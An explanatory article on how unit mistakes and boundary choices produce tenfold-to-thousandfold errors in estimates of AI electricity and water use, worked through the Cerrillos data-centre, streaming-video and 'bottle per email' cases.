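# How order-of-magnitude errors enter and spread through estimates of AI resource use

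## What does a figure for AI's energy, water or computation measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialised chips in data centres, which are large buildings full of computers. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, and many data centres evaporate water to carry that heat away. The power stations that supply the electricity often use water too. Companies, researchers, journalists and governments publish figures for the electricity, water and computation that AI uses. Some of these figures have been wrong by a factor of ten (an order of magnitude), and some by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. Several well-known figures were far too high, and others were far too low.

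A figure for AI's energy, water or computation measures a quantity in a unit, such as watt-hours or litres. It has a boundary, which sets what the estimate counts, such as the chips alone or the whole building. It usually also has a denominator, which is what the total is divided by, such as a prompt, a person or a year. A prompt here means one message from a user to an AI system, together with the reply. Many sources call this a query.

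A figure for AI's resource use depends on what it includes and what it is divided by. Suppose an invented AI assistant uses 0.48 watt-hours per prompt, including cooling and the rest of the building's overhead. Without that overhead, the figure is 0.40 watt-hours. With the overhead included but the energy counted per user, someone who sends 20 prompts a day accounts for 3.5 kilowatt-hours a year. These figures are all correct for the same machines doing the same work, but "0.48 kilowatt-hours per prompt" would be a thousand times too high.

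### The units

A watt measures power, the rate at which something uses energy. A watt-hour (Wh) is the energy a one-watt device uses in an hour. Multiplying power by time gives energy, just as multiplying speed by time gives distance. A data centre with a 100-megawatt supply, running at full load for all 8,760 hours of a year, uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or about 0.88 terawatt-hours.

Each prefix is a thousand times the one before it. For scale, the table below uses a 100-watt television and the average US home, which uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the television as an example, and *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) gives the household figure, which is an official one.

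| Unit | Watt-hours | Roughly enough for |
|---|---|---|
| watt-hour (Wh) | 1 | the television for 36 seconds |
| kilowatt-hour (kWh) | 1,000 | the television for 10 hours |
| megawatt-hour (MWh) | 1 million | one US home for five weeks |
| gigawatt-hour (GWh) | 1 billion | 95 US homes for a year |
| terawatt-hour (TWh) | 1 trillion | 95,000 US homes for a year |

Water figures come in litres, US gallons (3.79 litres) and cubic metres (1,000 litres, or 264 gallons).

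A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. A total in FLOP is comparable to energy, and a speed in FLOP/s (operations per second) is comparable to power. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) uses a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s for Nvidia's A100 chip. In an hour at that speed, the chip would do about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Real work runs slower, and the share of the maximum speed it reaches is called the chip's utilisation. At 40% utilisation, the chip would do about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour.

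Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Training builds a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer prompts. One run of a model on one input is a model call, and a single prompt can set off many. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for the greenhouse gases from the AI they buy, gives a range of 5 to more than 50 calls for a request to an agent, a system that works through a task in steps. A figure per prompt can therefore cover very different amounts of work. The white paper favors reporting per million tokens because the number of tokens grows with the length of the work, although a token from a large model still uses more resources than one from a small model.

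### What the boundary takes in

For electricity, the usual boundary question is whether to include overhead, which is the electricity a data centre uses for anything other than its computers. A data centre's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity divided by the electricity its computers use. Google's data centres average 1.09, according to Elsworth and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues give 1.2 to 1.7 as the typical range. At these values, leaving out the overhead makes an energy figure 8 to 41% too low, which is not enough to produce a tenfold error by itself.

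Water figures can differ by more than a factor of ten depending on what they include. Withdrawal is the water that a site takes from a source, and consumption is the part that it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. Google consumes 80% of what it withdraws, so its two figures are close. Adding off-site water (used at the power stations that supply the data centre) to on-site water (used at the data centre itself) can make a far larger difference. Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test* (2026) reports a calculation by Alex de Vries-Gao, a researcher at VU Amsterdam, based on Meta's 2025 disclosures, that off-site water was roughly 24 times on-site water. At that ratio, a figure for both is about 25 times a figure for the data centre alone. Nobody knows whether the ratio is typical, since Meta was the only one of the four big data-centre companies to publish its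 off-site water. Experts also do not agree that off-site water should be counted. Peter Gleick of the Pacific Institute, a water research group, told Axios that holding the companies to account for it was probably not totally fair, though he thought the question legitimate. Safia Kazi, writing for the professional association ISACA, names the very pure water used to make chips as another possible part of the count.

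Carbon figures depend on carbon intensity, the grams of carbon dioxide emitted per kilowatt-hour of electricity. Wang and colleagues use a world average of 445 grams. Google's figure for 2024 was 345 grams by the location-based method, which is based on the grids its data centres draw on, and 94 grams by the market-based method, which credits the company for the clean electricity it buys under contract. The choice of method therefore changes Google's carbon figures by a factor of 3.7 for the same electricity use.

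Anyone estimating the footprint of a prompt also has to decide whether to include a share of the resources used to train the model. In a worked example in *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, training makes up 32 to 56% of a company's AI emissions, depending on how many tokens the model serves in its lifetime. Including training would multiply a figure that omits it by 1.5 to 2.3.

### One invented prompt, worked through

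A top-down estimate starts from a measured total and divides it. Google's engineers work this way: they meter the machines and divide by the number of prompts. Outsiders rarely have the total, so most of them work bottom-up, building a figure from a single unit of use:

energy per prompt = chip power × time to answer ÷ prompts sharing the chip × PUE

Suppose the invented assistant runs on one chip that draws 720 watts. An answer takes 24 seconds, and the chip works on 12 prompts at once (batching). Each answer then uses 720 watts × 24 seconds ÷ 12 = 1,440 watt-seconds. Dividing by the 3,600 seconds in an hour gives 0.40 Wh, and multiplying by a PUE of 1.2 gives 0.48 Wh.

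Multiplying the prompt's electricity use by the right rates gives its carbon emissions and water consumption. At the world average of 0.445 grams of carbon dioxide per watt-hour, its 0.48 Wh produces 0.21 grams. Google's data centres consume 1.15 litres of water on site for each kilowatt-hour used by the computers alone. The computers use 0.40 Wh for the prompt, so on-site consumption is 0.40 × 1.15 = 0.46 millilitres. If the power stations consume 2 litres per kilowatt-hour (another invented number), they add 0.96 millilitres, because their rate applies to the full 0.48 Wh.

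Suppose an outsider plausibly guesses that the model needs two chips instead of one, that an answer takes 48 seconds instead of 24, and that 4 prompts share the hardware instead of 12. These guesses are wrong by factors of 2, 2 and 3. The errors multiply, so her estimate of 5.8 Wh is 12 times too high, as are her carbon and water figures. A colleague who errs by the same factors in the other direction gets 0.04 Wh, so their estimates differ by a factor of 144.

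Errors do not have to line up like this. If each of the three guesses is as likely to be too high as too low, there are eight equally likely combinations. Two of them give an error of 12, four give an error of 3, and in the remaining two the errors nearly cancel, leaving a factor of 1.3. Wang and colleagues, who estimate the emissions from training thousands of openly available models, count on some cancelling. They square the relative errors of the inputs, add them up and take the square root:

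ΔE / E ≈ √( Σ (Δxᵢ / xᵢ)² )

Here E is the estimate, each xᵢ is an input, and Δ marks the uncertainty in each. With three inputs, each uncertain by 20%, the rule gives an uncertainty of 35% in the estimate, compared with 73% in the worst case. The rule works for small, independent errors, but it is a poor guide when a single input may be off by a factor of three. The paper also compares its estimates with the emissions that developers reported for 292 models. After it excludes unreliable reports and extreme outliers, 74% of the estimates fall within a factor of two of the reported figures and 82% within a factor of three.

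For prompts, the weaker assumption is that errors in the inputs are independent. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* cites a study by Felipe Oviedo and colleagues in which public benchmarks overstated the energy of inference by 4 to 20 times. Such benchmarks often run one prompt at a time, and they miss other energy savings that come only with large-scale service. An outsider who takes several inputs from them will get several errors in the same direction.

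### Mistakes, uncertainty and different boundaries

Two published figures sometimes differ by a factor of ten because someone made a mistake, such as writing kilowatt-hours instead of watt-hours or dividing a year's electricity by a day's prompts. Someone can correct this kind of mistake by checking the calculation against its source.

An analyst who reports that the hypothetical prompt uses between 0.04 and 5.8 Wh has made no mistake, even if the range is too wide to be helpful. Only better data will narrow it. The figure becomes misleading when a newspaper prints one end of the range as the answer.

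Sometimes two different figures are both right. Elsworth and colleagues published figures of 0.24 Wh and 0.10 Wh for the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant in May 2025. The larger figure includes 0.14 Wh for the AI chips, 0.06 Wh for the ordinary processors and memory beside them, 0.02 Wh for machines kept idle in reserve and 0.02 Wh for the building's overhead. Counting only the AI chips reduces it to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the most efficient tenth of data centres reduces it further to 0.10 Wh. The smaller figure was calculated this way to imitate earlier benchmarks. When a reader can use the listed components to get from one figure to the other, that is a sign that the gap comes from definitions rather than error.

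According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, boundary choices alone can change published figures by an order of magnitude. Google's breakdown does not support this for the electricity used by an ordinary text prompt, where the choice of boundary changes the figure by a factor of 1.7. The claim is much more plausible for water, given Meta's ratio of 24, and for agents, where an analyst may count one model call out of fifty. A correct figure can still lead to a false conclusion if someone compares it with a figure that has a different boundary and attributes the difference to efficiency.

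### Why outsiders have to estimate

The estimate for the invented prompt uses the chip's rated power, which is public. It also depends on how many chips are used, how many prompts share them and where they run, which usually only the company knows.

In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) measured how much companies disclose about the AI models people use. They counted disclosure as direct if a model's developer reported energy use or emissions, even as an estimate, and as indirect if the developer released the model itself or its training computation, so that others could work out a figure. In May 2025, models with no disclosure handled 84% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. Models with indirect disclosure handled 14%, and models with direct disclosure 2%. Only one of the 20 most used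 models, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, had direct disclosure, and Meta reports its emissions from training, which tell a user little about the energy a prompt uses. OpenRouter's traffic is a partial sample because it excludes people who use an assistant through its maker's own app. But direct disclosure was also rare among 754 notable models released from 2010 to early 2025, peaking at 10% of the models released in 2022 and then falling.

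Newer counts of disclosure use other denominators. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) counts companies and finds that 10 of 13 leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in building their models. Google had published figures for a Gemini prompt earlier that year, but these did not count because the environmental questions in the underlying study, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), concern the final training run. This result, too, depends on where the boundary is drawn. Wang and colleagues count entries on Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models, and find that fewer than 0.2% of more than two million report any environmental footprint. That percentage understates disclosure because many of the entries are copies or converted versions that involved no new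 training.

Companies treat much of this information as commercially sensitive. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* accepts that concern as reasonable, but adds that withholding the information may hurt the companies because outside estimates tend to be too high. Ebert and colleagues reject the argument for secrecy because so many unknowns affect a model's energy use that a rival could hardly infer the model's design from the total.

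Ebert and colleagues compared eleven jurisdictions and found none that obliges companies to publish the energy their models use in inference. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the energy used in training, but the authorities who receive the documents must keep them confidential. In October 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, closed an inquiry into the subject and urged the European Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026). The Commission has meanwhile proposed a common rating scheme for data centres (*EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). These ratings will not show how much energy a prompt uses because, as Ebert and colleagues point out, a data centre that runs simple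 searches and one that runs models with long chains of reasoning can report the same totals even though they use vastly different amounts of energy per query.

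## How does a mistaken unit change a figure a thousandfold?

Many neighbouring units differ by a factor of a thousand, so putting the wrong unit after a correct number often makes the figure wrong by that factor. The best-documented case in writing about AI concerns a data centre that Google planned to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people in Santiago, Chile.

In her book *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao wrote that the data centre could use "more than one thousand times the amount of water" that the population of Cerrillos consumed in a year. With the right units, the two amounts are almost equal.

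### The sum, before and after the correction

Google's filing with the Chilean environmental authorities gave a flow of 169 litres a second. A year has 31,536,000 seconds, so the data centre's water comes to:

169 × 31,536,000 = 5,329,584,000 litres a year

For the residents, Hao used 5,097,946 litres in 2019. Dividing the first number by the second gives 1,045.

The residents' figure came from SMAPA, the municipal water utility, which was answering a freedom of information request. The number was right, but it was in cubic metres. In a correction of 17 December 2025, Hao (2025) multiplied it by 1,000 and divided again:

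5,329,584,000 ÷ 5,097,946,720 = 1.045

The ratio was a thousand times too large because its denominator, the residents' use, was a thousand times too small. The same mistake in Google's figure could have made the data centre's use look trivial. Either error is a power of ten, so the digits of the answer stay the same. Hao's division was correct, so rechecking it would not have revealed the mistake.

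In a new sentence she sent her publisher, Hao wrote that the data centre could use more water than the population of Cerrillos. The same day, she corrected a passage about AI's global water use.

### The check that would have caught it

Dividing the residents' figure by the number of residents and the days in a year is enough to expose the mistake:

5,097,946 litres ÷ 88,000 people ÷ 365 days = 0.16 litres per person per day

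If the water figure is in litres, each person uses about 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass for drinking, cooking, washing and flushing. If the same number is in cubic metres, each person uses about 160 litres a day, close to the 170 to 180 litres that people in Chilean cities use on average.

Andy Masley found the error this way in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (2025). He runs an effective altruism organisation in Washington, D.C., and disputes common claims about AI and water on his blog. He also found a study that put 2019 demand on SMAPA's network at 54,148,639 cubic metres for about 650,000 people. Cerrillos accounts for roughly a tenth of that demand, or 5.4 million cubic metres, which nearly matches the number in Hao's endnote once the unit is corrected.

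Hao and Masley discussed the figure's history after the post. Hao had been suspicious of it herself and had asked a Chilean colleague to find out whether SMAPA had given cubic metres instead of litres, but SMAPA did not reply. Her team then asked Chilean journalists and organisations that had followed the dispute over the data centre. They corroborated the figure, and she kept it. Their agreement was weak evidence about the unit, since people can recognise a figure from earlier coverage without knowing how the utility measured it. Dividing the figure by the population was a check that needed no outside source.

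The two still describe the source differently. Hao attributes the error to the document, which has the words "litros de agua" (litres of water). Masley objects that the table of results has no unit. The translation Hao posted is compatible with both accounts. The word "liters" appears in the original request, which SMAPA copied into its reply, but the answer below it refers only to "amounts". The table gives residential use as 5,097,946.72, which hints that the unit is not litres, since no utility knows a municipality's annual consumption to the nearest hundredth of a litre.

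Another figure in the same chapter could have revealed the error. Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Uruguay would use two million gallons a day, as much as 55,000 people use. The Cerrillos flow of 169 litres a second is 3.9 million gallons a day. At the Uruguayan rate, that would supply about 106,000 people, far fewer than 88 million, which is a thousand times the population of Cerrillos.

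### What remained in dispute

Masley estimates that the data centre would have used about 0.22 times as much water as the city, rather than the book's 1,000 times, and so puts the book's error at a factor of 4,500. The mistaken unit accounts for a factor of 1,000. The remaining factor of 4.5 depends on an assumption about how much of the 169 litres a second Google would have used.

Masley argues that 169 litres a second is a permitted maximum. He says a company applies for enough water to cool a full building on the hottest day and uses far less in an ordinary year. He compares it with Google's site at The Dalles, Oregon, which by his account had the same daily maximum and used about 275 million gallons in a year, or 20% of what that maximum would allow. For Cerrillos he rounds up to a million gallons a day, which he equates with 3% of the demand on SMAPA's network, or the use of 19,500 people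 (0.22 of 88,000).

His calculation also contains an error. A million gallons a day is about 1.39 billion litres a year, but he uses 1.77 billion, which makes the data centre's share too large. He also compares the data centre's use with that of a network supplying businesses as well as homes, which makes the equivalent number of residents smaller. The two effects roughly cancel. Taking 20% of Hao's corrected ratio directly gives 0.21.

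Hao gives two reasons for not discounting the maximum. First, the data centre was only a proposal and there is no scientific consensus on what discount to apply, so any choice would be speculation. Second, companies can ask for more water later. Amazon, for instance, asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the authorised consumption of three existing data centres by 48%.

Chilean records support parts of both positions. Ernesto Ríos (2020), the regional director of Chile's water authority, wrote that the owner proposed to use 169 of the 228 litres a second allowed by the project's water rights. Although 169 was below the legal limit, Santiago's environmental court, the Segundo Tribunal Ambiental (2024), called it a maximum flow, which the owner had used to model the effect on the aquifer over 30 years. The court also noted that the rights allowed permanent and continuous pumping.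 Hao's "could use" is therefore defensible, but the data centre would match her annual total only if it pumped at the maximum all year. Her Spanish example does not make up the difference, since raising Masley's 0.22 by 48% gives only 0.33.

Masley's discount is also fragile, because it comes from one site in one year. According to Google's *2025 Environmental Report* (2025), the company withdrew 461.1 million gallons at The Dalles in 2024 and consumed 361.4 million. These are 33% and 26% of the site's maximum, if that is still the figure Masley uses. The report also gives a withdrawal of 219.0 million gallons for Google's existing data centre in Quilicura, a municipality in Santiago. The table compares each of these amounts with what the residents of Cerrillos used in 2019.

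| If the Cerrillos data centre had used | Litres a year | Ratio to residents' use |
|---|---|---|
| 169 litres a second all year | 5.33 billion | 1.05 |
| as much as The Dalles withdrew in 2024 | 1.75 billion | 0.34 |
| as much as The Dalles used in 2021 | 1.04 billion | 0.20 |
| as much as Quilicura withdrew in 2024 | 0.83 billion | 0.16 |

Every row uses the correct units, and the highest ratio is still more than six times the lowest. The amount in the top row is high but physically possible, because Google withdrew almost exactly that much, 1,410 million gallons, at Council Bluffs, Iowa, the location where it used the most water in 2024. A city of 88,000 people could not have lived on a thousandth of that amount.

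A permitted maximum can also distort a comparison between two data centres. TIME reported that the Cerrillos permit allowed more than 14 times as much water as Google's Quilicura site consumes. Quilicura consumed 105 million gallons in 2023, according to BNamericas' *Google's water consumption at Chile datacenters rose in 2023* (2024), and the Cerrillos maximum is 1,408 million gallons a year. But this compares the most that Google could withdraw at Cerrillos with what Quilicura actually consumed. The ratio falls to 6.4 if the Cerrillos maximum is compared with Quilicura's actual withdrawal in 2024.

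In February 2022 Google proposed replacing the water-based cooling towers with air-cooled equipment, which would have ended the use of groundwater. Two years later the court partly annulled the project's approval because the authorities had not properly assessed the effect on the aquifer, including the effect of climate change. Google paused the project and then halted it, as Molly Taft of WIRED noted in an article that Undark republished, so there will be no meter reading to check the figure against. Taft also pointed out that a request for more than 100% of the water a city's residents use is large even without the extra factor of a thousand. The aquifer was already under so much pressure that Chile had banned new extraction rights there.

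### An earlier case: bits and bytes

A smaller unit error affected estimates for streaming video a few years earlier. In October 2019 a member of The Shift Project, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that half an hour of online video emitted 1.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as driving 6.28 kilometres. Several outlets then repeated this as a figure for Netflix.

George Kamiya, an analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), challenged the number in February 2020. He explains in the IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020) that The Shift Project had assumed video arrives at 3 megabits per second but apparently calculated with 3 megabytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so the result was eight times too high.

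Efoui Hess and Geist (2020), in *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, confirmed the mistake on the think tank's behalf that June. The AFP journalist had asked for a figure for 30 minutes of video, and their colleague calculated one during the interview from a spreadsheet that contained the error. Correcting the error lowered the figure from 1.6 to 0.2 kilograms. The think tank's published reports used a different method and did not include the figure.

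A rough check would have caught the error here too. Kamiya calculates that the original figure implied 6.1 kilowatt-hours of electricity for an hour of viewing. That is a steady draw of 6.1 kilowatts, enough to run 61 televisions of 100 watts each.

As at Cerrillos, fixing the unit did not end the disagreement. In December 2020, Kamiya revised his estimate to 0.018 kilograms for half an hour, which by his reckoning made the original claim about 90 times too high. The unit error accounts for a factor of 8, and other assumptions for the remaining factor of 11. He found that The Shift Project had overstated the energy needed per unit of data by about 35 times for data centres and 50 times for networks. It had also understated the energy used by viewers' devices by a factor of about four, because it assumed that people watched only on phones and laptops, while 70% of Netflix viewing was on televisions.

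Efoui Hess and Geist's corrected figure was still 4 to 7 times Kamiya's first estimate, and it is 11 times his revised one. This remaining disagreement sounds minor when they attribute 90% of the discrepancy to the unit error, because they calculate that percentage by subtraction. The correction removes 1.4 of the original 1.6 kilograms and leaves a gap of less than 0.2 kilograms.

### Units that are easy to confuse

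The table lists pairs of units that appear in estimates of energy, water and data. The error is the factor by which a figure is wrong if someone writes one unit in place of the other. The resulting figure can be too high or too low.

| Units | Size of the error |
|---|---|
| watt-hour and kilowatt-hour, or any other neighbouring pair up to the terawatt-hour | 1,000 |
| millilitre and litre | 1,000 |
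| litre and cubic metre | 1,000 |
| joule (one watt for one second) and watt-hour | 3,600 |
| megajoule and kilowatt-hour | 3.6 |
| US gallon and cubic metre | 264 |
| US gallon and litre | 3.8 |
| US gallon and imperial gallon | 1.2 |
| bit and byte | 8 |

Confusing kilowatts with kilowatt-hours produces an error whose size depends on the length of time covered. At a steady load, the two numbers are the same over one hour, but over a year they differ by a factor of 8,760, almost four orders of magnitude. FLOP and FLOP/s are easy to confuse in the same way when counting computation.

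The smallest error in the table is the hardest to notice. Tech Newsday's *Google reveals how much water its datacenter at Oregon gulps* (2022) converts the 274.5 million gallons that Google used at The Dalles in 2021 into "about 1.2 billion liters". That fits imperial gallons, but the same number of US gallons is 1.04 billion litres. The article also converts Google's total for the United States, 3.3 billion gallons, into 12.4 billion litres, which fits US gallons. Both results look reasonable for a data-centre company, so a comparison with daily life would not reveal that the first is about a fifth too high.

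## Why do estimates of the water used by one prompt differ by a factor of more than a thousand?

Published estimates of the water used by a single chatbot reply range from about a quarter of a millilitre to more than half a litre. The gap comes from differences in method rather than a mistaken unit, because the estimates use very different figures for the electricity per reply and only some of them include the water that power stations use.

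The first widely known figure came from Shaolei Ren's group at the University of California, Riverside, in *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimated that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, consumes 500 millilitres of water for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length replies. In September 2024 the Washington Post, working with Ren, published a much higher figure for a later model, GPT-4. Thier (2025), in *California wildfires raise alarm on water-guzzling AI like ChatGPT*, gives it as 519 millilitres for one 100-word email.

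Three companies published their own figures in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June that an average ChatGPT prompt uses 0.000085 gallons of water. The French developer Mistral published its figure in July, and Elsworth and colleagues published Google's in August.

| Model and date of estimate | Water | What it counts | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 2023 | 10 to 50 ml | cooling and power stations | reply of 150 to 300 words |
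| GPT-4, September 2024 | 519 ml | cooling and power stations | 100-word email |
| ChatGPT, June 2025 | 0.32 ml | not stated | "average" prompt |
| Mistral Large 2, July 2025 | 45 ml | life cycle | reply of 400 tokens |
| Gemini, August 2025 | 0.26 ml | cooling only | median text prompt |

Altman never defined an "average" query or said whether his figure includes training, as Molly Taft pointed out in Undark. The figure probably covers only water consumed on site at data centres, not at power stations. He put the electricity at 0.34 Wh per query, so his water figure works out at 0.95 litres per kilowatt-hour, close to the 1.15 litres that Google's data centres consume on site. Generating a kilowatt-hour in the United States consumes about 3.1 litres on average, so a figure that included that water would probably be above 1 millilitre per query.

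Mistral's figure of 45 millilitres comes from a life-cycle assessment, which normally also covers making the equipment. At the rates Li and colleagues use for the United States, that much water would correspond to 11 Wh of electricity per reply, about 30 times Altman's figure. Some of the water may therefore have been used in manufacturing, although a less efficient service would also raise the figure.

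Elsworth and colleagues describe Google's 0.26 millilitres per prompt as orders of magnitude below earlier estimates of 45 to 50 millilitres. But both earlier estimates count more sources of water use, and 50 millilitres is the top of the range for GPT-3. For cooling alone, Li and colleagues' US average is 2.2 millilitres, which is about 8 times Google's figure, while 50 millilitres is about 190 times it. Ren told a science writers' meeting in November 2025 that comparing such figures directly, without context, is "not really meaningful", according to CASW's *Uncovering the tangled story behind AI's water use*.

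### The arithmetic behind the bottle

Li and colleagues apply an on-site rate to the servers' electricity and an off-site rate to the whole building's:

water per reply = server energy × (on-site rate + PUE × off-site rate)

For GPT-3 in Microsoft's US data centres, the averages give:

0.004 kWh × (0.550 + 1.170 × 3.142) = 0.0169 litres

The estimate is 16.9 millilitres of water per reply, of which 2.2 evaporate on site and 14.7 at power stations, so a bottle covers about 30 replies. The quoted range of 10 to 50 replies per bottle reflects location, since every row of the table uses the same 4 Wh per reply. A bottle covers 10.5 replies in Washington State and 70 in Ireland, which is outside that range.

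The 4 Wh figure comes from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, which put the electricity for generating 100 pages of text at about 0.4 kWh, or 4 Wh per page. Li and colleagues suspect that this covers only the electricity used by the AI chips while producing text, and they call their own estimate conservative. In support, they cite a benchmark in which Falcon-180B, a model about the size of GPT-3, used 16 Wh per request. This is weak support, because such benchmarks tend to overstate the energy that commercial services use.

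The Post's figure uses the same method with a new value for energy. According to Masley, in *I might have found the specific way*, the article assumed 140 Wh for the email. Adding the two US water rates and multiplying gives almost exactly the published answer:

0.140 kWh × (0.550 + 3.142) = 0.517 litres

This calculation leaves out the PUE, which would raise the result to 592 millilitres. Either way, most of the water is used off-site. Without the PUE, about 77 millilitres evaporate at the data centre and 440 at power stations.

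The energy assumption accounts for nearly all of the difference. It is 35 times the value for GPT-3, while the water per kilowatt-hour hardly changes. The reply is also shorter, 100 words instead of 150 to 300, so the energy per word rose by a factor of roughly 50 to 100. Masley checks whether this is plausible using the servers' power draw. The servers that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so 140 Wh would run one for 50 seconds to write a single email. Such servers answer many prompts at once and spend only a few seconds on each.

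### Where the 140 watt-hours came from

Masley has tried to reconstruct the energy figure from Ren's other statements. Ren said on a podcast that writing two emails with GPT-4 took enough energy to drive a Tesla Model 3 for a mile, which is about 137 Wh per email. He also said he had extrapolated from small open models to GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Masley calculated from the group's published work that a 150-word email from Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters, needs 5.1 Wh. GPT-4 would be 26 times as large, and 26 × 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh, close to the 137 Wh from the podcast.

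Ren gave another account in an email for Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*. He said the energy value came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits and the on-site water rates came from technology companies' disclosures. EcoLogits is a free tool from the French non-profit GenAI Impact that estimates the footprint of AI models.

The two accounts name different sources, but in both, someone measured a small model and scaled the result up to a model whose size was not public. EcoLogits also starts from measurements of open models, in which energy per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters. It then applies that relationship to commercial models using leaks and cost estimates, as co-founder Caroline Jean-Pierre explains in Lucks (2025), *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*. Rincé and Banse (2025) write in *EcoLogits* that they have to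 make "educated guesses" about the size of such models and the hardware they run on.

Masley sees four ways in which the scaling went wrong:

- GPT-4 was reportedly a mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token. About 280 billion of its parameters would have been active at a time, which makes the estimate 6 times too high.
- Ren's group had assumed that energy rises in proportion to the length of the text, although measurements on a similar model suggest a much smaller rise. This adds a factor of 1.5.
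- The underlying benchmark was less efficient than a commercial service, by a factor of 4 to 20.
- The Post may have labelled an estimate for 100 to 200 words as one for 100 words, for another factor of 1.5.

Multiplied together, these errors make the estimate 54 to 270 times too high and imply a true value of 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley concedes that the errors are not fully independent. Two of them also depend on his guess about the Llama calculation, but the benchmark problem doesn't depend on that guess because it affected EcoLogits too. On the EcoLogits discussion page, the user cleophass pointed out that the tool gave up to 35.1 Wh for a prompt to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, while a newer study had found between 0.42 and 1.8 Wh. The maintainers replied that their method "might overshoot", mostly because their benchmark was far from large-scale commercial use.

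Ren now says that nobody should use the 2024 figure of 519 millilitres to describe ChatGPT in general or today's systems. He told Sentient that it was "time-specific, assumption-based" and the best estimate possible with the information then available. At the time of Sentient's article, the EcoLogits estimate for an email from ChatGPT was 6.11 millilitres, about 85 times lower. Ren attributes the drop to new methods and data, and considers it broadly consistent with the 33-fold fall in energy that Google reported for its median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. A 33-fold fall would reduce the 2024 figure to only 16 millilitres, so something else must account for the remaining factor of 2.6.

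In a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Endowment (Bateman and Masley, 2026, *Is AI as Bad for the Environment as Everyone Thinks?*), Masley said that Ren no longer agreed with the bottle figure at all. He estimated that current models use about one-thirtieth as much water, which would be about 17 millilitres. Ren himself described the figure only as out of date. The server check and the maintainers' reply suggest that it was too high even for 2024.

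### From one email to every prompt

Early coverage included the number of prompts: Fortune (2023) reported in September that ChatGPT used 500 millilitres of water for a series of 5 to 50. The estimate of one bottle for a single prompt came a year later from the same researcher and was for a different model, so journalists did not create it by dropping the number from "10 to 50 replies".

Coverage then conflated the two estimates. Crouse (2024) gave the 519 millilitre figure in *Sending One Email With ChatGPT is the Equivalent of Consuming One Bottle* and said that the Post's reporting was based on *Making AI Less "Thirsty"*. But that paper estimated one bottle for every 30 average replies. It supplied the method and water rates for the new estimate, but not the 140 Wh.

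People soon applied the figure for the email to any prompt. Masley's examples include a November 2024 headline in Engineering & Technology magazine about a bottle "per 100-word request" and a popular TikTok video that ends with the claim that each prompt uses a whole bottle. Tom's Hardware reported "up to 3 bottles" for 100 words, which fits Washington State, where Li and colleagues put water rates at 2.8 times the US average.

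The Post's stated 140 Wh accounts for the roughly 30-fold increase over the GPT-3 estimate of 16.9 millilitres per reply, without any confusion of units. Anyone tracing the error could still suspect such a confusion, because Americans know the half-litre bottle as a 16.9-ounce bottle. Writing ounces for millilitres would have turned the old figure into a full bottle, an increase of almost the same size.

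Later papers also used the GPT-3 estimate without its context. *GPTFootprint* (2025) describes a browser extension that counts 16.9 millilitres for every ChatGPT query, whatever the model or length. In September 2026, *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* (2026) still gave 500 millilitres for 10 to 50 "AI responses", without mentioning in that sentence that the responses came from GPT-3.

### What separates 519 millilitres from 0.26

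The bottle holds about 2,000 times as much water as Google estimates for a Gemini prompt. If Ren used the US average for on-site water, the ratio breaks down as follows.

| Difference | Bottle | Gemini | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by the servers | 140 Wh | 0.226 Wh | × 620 |
| Water at power stations | counted | left out | × 6.7 |
| On-site water per kilowatt-hour | 0.55 litres | 1.15 litres | ÷ 2.1 |

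Whether to count off-site water is a choice about what an estimate covers. If generating Google's 0.24 Wh used the US average of 3.1 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, power stations would add 0.75 millilitres and bring the Gemini prompt to about 1 millilitre. The gap would shrink from a factor of 2,000 to about 500.

The on-site rates differ because the companies cool different buildings in different climates. Here that difference narrows the gap, since Microsoft's US average is about half of Google's. Location can matter much more. In Li and colleagues' table, the total for the same GPT-3 reply is nearly seven times as high in Washington State as in Ireland. The rate for one place can also change between datasets. The on-site rate for Texas is 1.82 litres per kilowatt-hour in an October 2023 version of the table, reproduced in *Recommendations for public action towards sustainable generative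 AI systems* (2024), but 0.25 in the later version.

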